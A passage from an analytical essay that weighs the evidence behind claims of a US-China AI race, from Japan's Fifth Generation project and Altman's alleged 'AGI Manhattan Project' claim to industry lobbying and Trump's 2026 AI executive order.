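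He also said he would like someone to find out whether governments more often overrate or underrate their rivals, perhaps starting with the United States during and after the Second World War. A researcher could do a narrower version of that study with the declassified estimates, listing every dissent in them over a decade or two, famous or not, and counting how often the dissenters were right and how often the majority later adopted their view.

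## Tracing claims about rival AI programmes to their sources

Belfield wanted AI researchers to check whether they were really in a race. One way to check is to trace a claim about a rival to its source, then find out what evidence the source offered, who examined it and what policy followed. Satellite photographs of launch sites eventually provided a rigorous test of estimates of Soviet missiles. Few claims about rival AI programmes have faced a comparable test, so the original evidence for them matters more.

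Tracing a claim can show whether the speaker offered evidence, but not whether the speaker had secret evidence or whether the claim was false. In November 2026, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models that ends with a classified annex. The public can follow up the open findings but can't know whether the annex strengthens them or raises doubts about them.

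### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Americans feared losing an AI race to Japan long before they feared losing one to China. In October 1981 Japan's trade and industry ministry invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo and described a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers. The machines would reason from stored knowledge, understand ordinary language and run on many processors at once. A new institute in Tokyo began the work in 1982.

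Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the warning to American readers in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that Japan could use AI to take the lead in computing and called for a national response. Anyone could examine their evidence, because the Japanese had published their plan and welcomed visitors. Japanese firms had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, which gave the ambition some credibility. Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest, having co-founded companies that sold expert systems, a type of AI close to what Japan wanted to build.

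In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its plan for a Strategic Computing Initiative that would cost about $600 million over its first five years. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its managers already wanted more powerful computers, and the Japanese project helped them make their case to Congress. American companies formed a joint research consortium, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures.

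Japan ended the main project in 1992. Its researchers had built parallel computers and programming languages to run on them, but few customers wanted either, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap by then. The ministry gave the software away. It had spent about $400 million, while the United States, which had feared falling behind Japan, spent about $1 billion through DARPA over roughly the same period.

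Feigenbaum and McCorduck correctly identified what Japan intended but overestimated its chances of success. A published plan is good evidence of what a government wants but poor evidence that it will succeed, especially in research. DARPA also missed most of its own targets, but its funding advanced parallel computing, and later DARPA-funded work on planning software helped the US military schedule transport for the 1991 Gulf War. These benefits were good reasons to fund computer science regardless of what Japan was doing.

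### Altman's Chinese Manhattan Project

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman in The New Yorker. They reported that, starting in 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, recounts that when officials pressed Altman for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, he made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project.

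One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." Some retellings go further. Landymore writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, and Kanchwala writes that Altman may have exaggerated or invented the threat. But the official's remark is about how Altman used the claim, and people can make a sales pitch out of something they believe. Altman may have heard a rumour and believed it because it suited him. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, and he could have heard a garbled account of it, though nobody has shown that he did.

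The officials' failure to find evidence counts heavily against the literal claim. The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and a Chinese programme on that scale would have been hard to hide. But a well-funded Chinese laboratory with a few hundred researchers would have been much easier to miss. In 2017 a laboratory of that size might have been enough for a serious attempt at AGI, since OpenAI itself was small.

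The story also relies on people's memories of private meetings nine years earlier. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew on staff memos about "alleged deceptions and manipulations", so Farrow and Marantz had more reason to include an anecdote about a false claim than one about a claim that proved true.

They also reported that, in the same year, OpenAI's leaders discussed what staff called the "countries plan". Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, reportedly suggested playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation needed to give OpenAI money, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous." The leaders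 dropped the plan after some employees threatened to resign. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI calls this description of the discussions "ridiculous". The denial does not address what Altman told the intelligence officials.

The government did not give OpenAI the billions, and the company later raised the money from Microsoft and other investors. This case therefore doesn't fit Lovely's pattern, in which claims without evidence drive policy. The officials asked for a source, checked the claim themselves and were not persuaded. Unlike the public, they could question Altman in person and search secret intelligence. But their conclusion stayed private for years, so it could not help anyone outside government judge similar claims.

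### Wang's threefold figure

According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 that Chinese spending on AI was three times America's. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, had won a $249 million contract with the Defense Department the year before.

The figure is hard to check because it could refer to total, government or military spending on AI, and it could be measured in dollars or as a share of a budget. A country with a military budget a quarter the size of America's could devote three times as large a share of it to AI and still spend 25% less on AI than America.

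The choice of definition matters a great deal, as figures for research and development (R&D) in all fields show. The figures come from *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the China commission's (USCC) 2024 report. The two middle rows are calculated from the chapter's totals and percentages.

| Measure, 2021 | United States | China | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
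| All R&D | $806 billion | $668 billion | 0.83 |
| Government-funded R&D, at about 20% in both countries | $161 billion | $134 billion | 0.83 |
| The same, but with 60% for China | $161 billion | $401 billion | 2.5 |
| R&D by high-tech companies | $529 billion | $154 billion | 0.29 |

The 60% comes from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which counted tax incentives and off-budget finance as government support for Chinese science and technology. That broad count may describe China's system fairly, but the third row compares it with a narrow count for the United States. This difference alone turns an American lead into a Chinese lead of two and a half times. Someone who preferred the opposite conclusion could quote the last row, in which American companies outspend Chinese ones by more than three to one. Adjusting for lower Chinese wages reduces that lead to 80%.

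None of these figures is for AI. In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, provisionally estimated that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, not the tens of billions that some people had quoted. They thought this was broadly comparable with American government plans. Spending could have risen a lot by 2023, so their estimate can't refute Wang, but it does mean that a ratio of three to one needed a source.

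Announced totals also overstate what China's government spends. Local and central authorities set up "guidance funds", which mix state and private money and direct it to favoured industries such as AI. Ngor Luong, a CSET analyst who testified to the commission about Chinese AI investment, studied these funds with two colleagues. They found that most fell short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. The funds' targets add up to much more than the money they invested.

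Private investment strongly suggests the opposite. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading AI developers, raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market flotation combined, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. If Wang meant total spending on AI, he was almost certainly wrong. If he meant government spending, broadly defined, he may have been right, but a member of Congress who heard only the ratio would probably not have guessed that he meant this.

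The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. The Pentagon published its 2024 request in March 2023, and Wang didn't testify until that July, so his testimony can't have prompted the request, though it may have helped to protect the money in Congress.

### Helberg's claim and the commission's report

When the commission published its 2024 report, Jacob Helberg told Reuters: "China is racing towards AGI ... It's critical that we take them extremely seriously." Unlike Wang, he was making a claim about intent. Lovely checked the report for evidence and wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that its 793 pages contained only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked Helberg for comment but got no reply.

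The technology chapter supports his claim. It recommends that Congress authorise multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommends a "DX" rating for AI equipment, which would give orders priority for scarce supplies. The pages that follow cover chips, computing power, models, data, researchers and weapons without mentioning AGI.

The commission did have evidence of other Chinese ambitions, more than Lovely's essay suggests. It described Chinese plans to lead the world in AI and use it to leapfrog the American military. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, CSET researchers had found 119 directly related to AI, most often for autonomous vehicles. The commission warned that the sample was small and predated ChatGPT. It also noted that China had built its first atomic bomb through a national project, which suggests that Beijing could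 organise a crash programme for AGI if it decided to. Helberg's claim, however, was about whether Beijing had made that decision.

On position, the commission's evidence mostly favoured the United States:

- Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
- More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers had told The New York Times that Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba had put the gap at two years or more.
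- The United States had 57% of the world's "elite" AI researchers in 2022, against China's 12%.

The trend was less comfortable for Americans. In 2019 the United States had employed 65% of those researchers and China under 3%.

The commission argued that whoever leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power. If that is true of AGI, it could justify an American programme even if China had none. But that argument is about the value of leading, while Helberg's statement to Reuters was about what China was doing. According to Lovely, the statement went unchallenged in a news story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report.

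Some of the strongest sceptical material is in a footnote to the chapter, much as agencies' dissents were in the missile estimates. The footnote cites "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They criticised the excitement over WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. They argued that size alone didn't make a model better, and that the researchers who demonstrated WuDao had chosen questions that made it look good. The commission cited these sceptics but did not answer them when it recommended the race.

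Helberg also helped to gather the evidence. The chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, and the transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), opens with his statement as co-chair. The hearing was one of six held in public that year, according to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). He was well placed to ask witnesses whether Beijing was pursuing AGI and to put their answers in the report.

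Lovely drew a stronger conclusion from the gap. Posting as garrison, he told a reader that the commission's failure to find evidence for the claim was "actually pretty convincing evidence in itself." As in the searches for Soviet missile bases, finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. The chapter does not discuss Chinese views on AGI, for or against, which suggests that the commission did not look very hard. Lovely's observation is therefore better as a criticism of the commission than as evidence about China.

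The word "China" is also ambiguous. A commenter in the same discussion distinguished a country racing to AGI from companies that quickly copy American firms trying to build it. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, have said they want to build AGI. Helberg had a reasonable case if he meant those companies, but if he meant the Chinese state, he needed evidence that the government had ordered or funded work on AGI, and he offered none.

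The physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, described his meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers on a podcast in 2024. The pseudonymous writer Gwern summarised Hsu's impressions in a comment that Lovely reprinted: China had no AI Manhattan Project, and its leaders were confident that Chinese firms could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. Hsu's impressions deserve some weight because they go against his usual view. But they come from one person's conversations, and people working on a secret programme would not have told him about it.

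The chapter also contains the technical mistakes that Lovely found. The commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that few AI specialists checked the text, but they are not evidence of what Beijing wants. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different targets, so Congress could not tell from the definition when its programme had succeeded.

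The recommendation had less effect than its prominence suggested. Officials in the second Trump administration disagreed about whether AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." The administration still spoke of a race, but The Wire China described it as more concerned with keeping American technology dominant around the world.

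### The commission after 2024

The commission's emphasis has also shifted. In 2025 it urged Congress to set a national goal for quantum computing by 2030. In March 2026 its staff published *Two Loops*, which repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about factories. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and manufacturers use them in factories, which then produce data that competitors can't get from the internet. Because open models need less computing power to use, the staff argued, limits on advanced chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way.

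The commission addressed data again that August, warning that data from Chinese industry could give China an edge in software for commercial and military robots, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of a Reuters story. Kuiken said the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy. The full annual report, released in November, made 30 recommendations and marked ten as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The two technology chapters listed in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover data and Chinese efforts to control every layer of AI, from chips to models.

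These are still arms-race claims, but outsiders can test them more easily than Helberg's. They can count the robots in Chinese factories, see which companies trade data and measure how well the resulting software works. The commission may have shifted because it learned from better evidence about Chinese priorities. A less generous explanation is that it would have found a race in any technology it examined. One test is whether it ever reports that China has fallen behind and therefore recommends spending less.

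The commission has also had trouble getting evidence from China. In July 2026, Kuiken led its first delegation there in seven years and complained afterwards that many of the meetings it wanted had not taken place. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. A Chinese executive who spoke frankly to it would take a risk for little benefit. Because the commission is known for its warnings, it may therefore hear less from the people best placed to correct it. Chinese officials who refuse to meet it also make its worst assumptions harder to disprove.

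### Sceptics who were surprised

Sceptics and confident officials have made claims about Chinese technology that later looked wrong. In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, including the licensed version of Google's Android phone software. Leading technology publications feared that losing Android would harm Huawei irreparably, and Western critics dismissed Huawei's replacement, HarmonyOS, as a modified copy of Android. Five years later, by the commission's account, HarmonyOS ran on more than 900 million devices. Huawei had a huge home market and state support, but the critics already knew about these advantages.

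In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told a defence forum that the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" and would not let it close the gap. The Atlantic Council quotes her speech as a statement of American strategy. Raimondo ran the department that enforced export controls on chips, so she was pursuing a competitive policy towards China while saying that it was behind.

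On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek let anyone download R1. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. The release evidently surprised investors. The following Monday Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

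The lag may have been shorter than Raimondo thought even before R1. Analysts cited by the commission said that by June 2024, models from Baidu and Zhipu AI had by some measures matched the quality of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier, in March 2023. R1 cut the gap to about four months. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, and they cover only publicly available models. OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before showing it to anyone, so the real gap between the laboratories was probably larger.

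R1 doesn't directly refute the claim that "China is two years behind", which described the position in 2023. The forecast that "China can't catch up" looked poor within 13 months. The commission also quotes Yasheng Huang, an MIT professor, who said that China was "incredibly good at scaling an existing invention" but less good at making breakthroughs. R1 fits that description fairly well, since DeepSeek followed a path that OpenAI had already shown to be possible. Toner, Xiao and Ding's criticism of WuDao still stands, because another company's later success doesn't make the WuDao demonstration more honest.

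The size of the American lead mattered in the debate over regulation. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote partly to show that the United States could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. If Chinese companies are two years behind, a rule that delays American models by six months still leaves a lead of a year and a half. If they are four months behind and the rule doesn't affect them, the same delay puts them two months ahead. Sceptics who overestimated the lead therefore made regulation look less harmful to it than it was, just as hawks who inflate the threat make regulation look more harmful.

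Hawks also drew doubtful conclusions from R1. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said the model proved that President Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had "hamstrung" American companies. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so he was not responding to the model's success. That success also did not show that the order had slowed American companies, which still had the stronger models.

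R1 also did little to settle the dispute about Beijing's intentions. A private company built it with money from a Chinese hedge fund, so its quality is evidence of what Chinese engineers can do but is weak evidence of what the state has ordered.

The House Homeland Security Committee found in 2026 that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can do this by training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. If the committee is right, Chinese companies can stay close behind as long as American companies keep releasing better models, but will find it harder to pass them. An American slowdown would then slow Chinese companies too, at least for a while, and the six-month delay in the example would shrink the lead by less than it first appears.

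## What lobbying, appointments and public language show

Altman, Wang and Helberg were among many speakers who invoked an AI race with China. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the American technology industry promoted the idea between 2017 and 2025. In an article for Transformer that presents much of this work, Liu reports that companies cited the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In the article, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an exaggeration, since China hawks have lost several policy disputes.

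The article draws on advertisements, testimony, contracts, campaign spending and interviews. It begins in 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored piece in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had jogged around Tiananmen Square.

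These examples show that companies used the race argument often and for many purposes, but not how much they relied on it, because the article doesn't count the times the same executives talked about jobs or medicine instead. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race and have legitimate concerns.

The article discloses that its main subject overlaps with its funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is the primary funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation works on catastrophic risks, including those from AI, so it has reason to welcome an article that blames race talk for weak regulation. But the article also describes how groups the foundation funded helped spread the race argument.

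### Commissions and staff

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and industry insiders held many of the other seats. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans."

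In October 2022, about 19 months later, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer cites a WIRED report that credits much of the key work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had also served on Schmidt's commission and later headed RAND. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House advisers on technology. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

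This record fits either a small network that wanted export controls and had the influence to get them, or an administration that already worried about China and hired people who had studied the problem. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The first Trump administration restricted Huawei in 2019, before the commission reported, and Biden's officials also seem to have believed what they said. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, and that the team wanted "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch."

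The controls also cost Nvidia and American equipment makers sales, so they are hard to explain as a favour to the technology industry in general. But American AI developers gained from restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

David Sacks, the first AI adviser in Trump's second administration, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan joined the administration from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios from Scale AI. Helberg, who became an under secretary of state, was also an adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive.

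Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. The fund raised $239 million, so each gift was about 0.4% of the total. Gifts of that size may have helped donors get a meeting, but they don't explain why one donor would get its way over another.

Biden's advisers wanted to keep advanced chips away from China, partly because they thought AGI might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance. Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. The change of staff seems to have affected which policies officials justified with the race claim much more than whether they believed it.

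### Contracts and investments

Some of the people who warned about China also sold software to the Pentagon. Karp said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would, and that "we have to dominate." His company, Palantir, won contracts that allow the government to buy up to $10 billion of its products and services. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." The ad included a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan.

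Leopold Aschenbrenner had a different kind of financial interest. His 2024 essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is some evidence that he believed his forecast, since people who expect a boom tend to invest in it. But he now earns more if governments and investors believe him, which is a reason to treat his later forecasts with extra care.

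Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it can support the controls without that loss. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that became democratic. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. Anthropic later set out two scenarios for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The United States secures its lead in computing power in one, and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI in the other.

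David Feith makes a similar case in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He grants that China has excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government that can mobilise industry. But he thinks that computing power will matter most and that China's best AI chips are much weaker than America's, partly because of export controls. He also argues that the contest will decide whether AI serves governments that restrain power or ones that concentrate it. Others can measure the gap in chips, whatever Feith's or Anthropic's motives. The claim that computing power will decide the contest is a forecast, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it being right.

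### Campaigns against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI." Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written that Chinese global dominance was "the single greatest risk of AI."

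The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. The campaign's backers got the result they wanted, but many companies and politicians had opposed the bill for other reasons, and there is no good evidence that the warning about China was decisive.

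In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran a national campaign of Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead." In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a national super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta also started two super PACs.

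The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Companies can cite the race to ask for both fewer rules and more public support. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* compares the industry's methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Tobacco companies' internal documents eventually showed that they knew smoking was dangerous while they denied it in public. No comparable record has come out in which AI executives privately dismiss the race they warn about, which limits the comparison with tobacco.

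Kelly has also used the arms-race claim against people who disagree. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI, Kelly said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it." The accusation didn't silence Sanders, who has a Senate seat and a national following, but a similar one might do more to discourage a junior researcher who depends on government grants.

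### Counting the word "China"

OpenAI's 2025 comments on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. Its appearance in every proposal matters more than the total, since a long document could easily contain 30 mentions. But the administration had asked for advice on a plan to secure American dominance in AI, so most companies had reason to mention rivals. Comparing OpenAI's comments with those of organisations that had nothing to sell would better show how unusual they were.

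A simple count can also mislead when people are writing more about AI in general. *Mainframes*, a 2020 CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Catherine Aiken, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number of articles that presented AI as a competition was growing, but their share of all articles about AI was falling. The data end before ChatGPT, so the share may have risen since.

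Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, sampled 300,000 words by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The four dominant metaphors were a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war and a building project. Stone found that industry speakers used metaphors deliberately, while campaigners for safer AI did not. Divided equally among the six groups and three places, the sample would provide only about 17,000 words for each combination, the equivalent of a few long speeches. The race metaphor also does not necessarily refer to a race against China.

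*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing rather than counting words. It concludes that the narrative came largely from "securitisation", the process by which officials and commentators turn a technology with civilian and military uses into a matter of national security. The critics it reviews argue that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves technology and defence companies. A review like this is more useful for collecting arguments than for judging how common each view is in Washington, because people who write about a "narrative" tend to be sceptical of it already.

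Witnesses have also argued for lighter regulation from opposite views of China's rules. Zuckerberg argued that America would fall behind because Chinese companies faced different rules. At one of the Senate hearings analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, warned senators against adopting China's regulations, arguing that they did harm.

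Politicians from both American parties talk about an AI race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." Joe Biden had said much the same in his farewell address. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek released R1, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Race language can't explain why one side of a debate wins if nearly everyone in the debate uses it.

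People in China hear this language too. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a message meant for one country makes its rival more hawkish.

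### The order that Trump postponed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

The order was partly a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic had limited its release because it feared criminals would use it to attack banks, hospitals and other essential services. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft order as about the mildest written response the government could have made. Most of it told agencies to protect their own computers. It also let developers show their most capable models to the government up to 90 days before releasing them to other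 trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a secret test. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

Trump told reporters "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Kennedy, in warning of a missile gap, had claimed the United States was behind. Trump said it was ahead but reached a similar conclusion, that the government should put the race first.

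Several news organisations agree that David Sacks called Trump that morning. He had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, and officials believed he supported it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks feared the review would work as a licensing system in practice, slow down new models and become compulsory under a later president. He also thought regulation would make America fall behind China.

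Accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign the order. Semafor reported that both men had helped Sacks persuade the White House, with support from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post reported that calls from all three had convinced Trump. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk replied "This is false". He said he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

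Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Both this and the denials could be true, because Trump might have decided early on Thursday after hearing from Sacks, then talked to Musk and Zuckerberg later that morning. The denials do contradict the stronger claim that Musk and Zuckerberg changed his mind, and no published record of the calls settles whether they did.

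The case against Sacks is stronger. His call probably caused the delay, because the White House was still planning a ceremony the day before. It is less clear whether the China argument persuaded Trump. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted." *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the remark about doomers to Sacks, but Axios did not name its source. If Trump dislikes regulation, he could have used China as a convenient public reason for a decision he would have made anyway.

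Sacks's worry about licensing was plausible. A White House official told TechCentral.ie that the order wasn't compulsory but that all the companies had promised to comply. If every leading developer has made that promise, refusing later would be awkward. The 90-day period also had drawbacks, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, wrote that reasonable people could disagree about them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, which might be more than the government's testers could handle. Others in the industry asked why the Treasury should lead on cybersecurity.

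The companies disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary review, while some in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Trump's supporters were also split. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just urged him to make testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed, although he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. His position shows that a China hawk can favour oversight of American AI.

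### Twelve days later

Trump signed an order on 2 June. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a WIRED report, executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend, and Sacks joined a meeting by phone that Monday.

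The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of the draft's 90. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds only one other notable change, a formal role for the commerce secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey concluded that Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war." CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded nearly the opposite, that people who want to accelerate AI still dominated the administration. Both conclusions can be right, because Sacks changed little in the draft, but the draft had already given up on licensing, which some officials had discussed earlier that month.

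Sacks welcomed the result. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him saying companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases." The following week, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said the American lead was six to nine months and that "every month counts."

On those figures, a 90-day delay would use up a third to a half of the lead, and a 30-day delay a ninth to a sixth, which makes his preference for 30 days look reasonable. But the delays would not add up from one model to the next. If every model reached customers three months late, the tenth would also be three months late. Developers could keep using a model internally during the review and start training the next one, though they would lose three months of revenue and customer feedback.

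The government was intervening in AI even without the delayed order. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but applied less scrutiny to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that was almost as capable. A published procedure might have led it to treat the two companies more equally.

### Selling chips to win the race

Hawks have lost some of their clearest disputes over chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. It lifted the restriction in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. The sales resumed over the objections of security experts, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts in an article that stresses the commercial motives. In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200,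 a decision the podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed soon afterwards. The H200 has more than six times the H20's raw processing speed.

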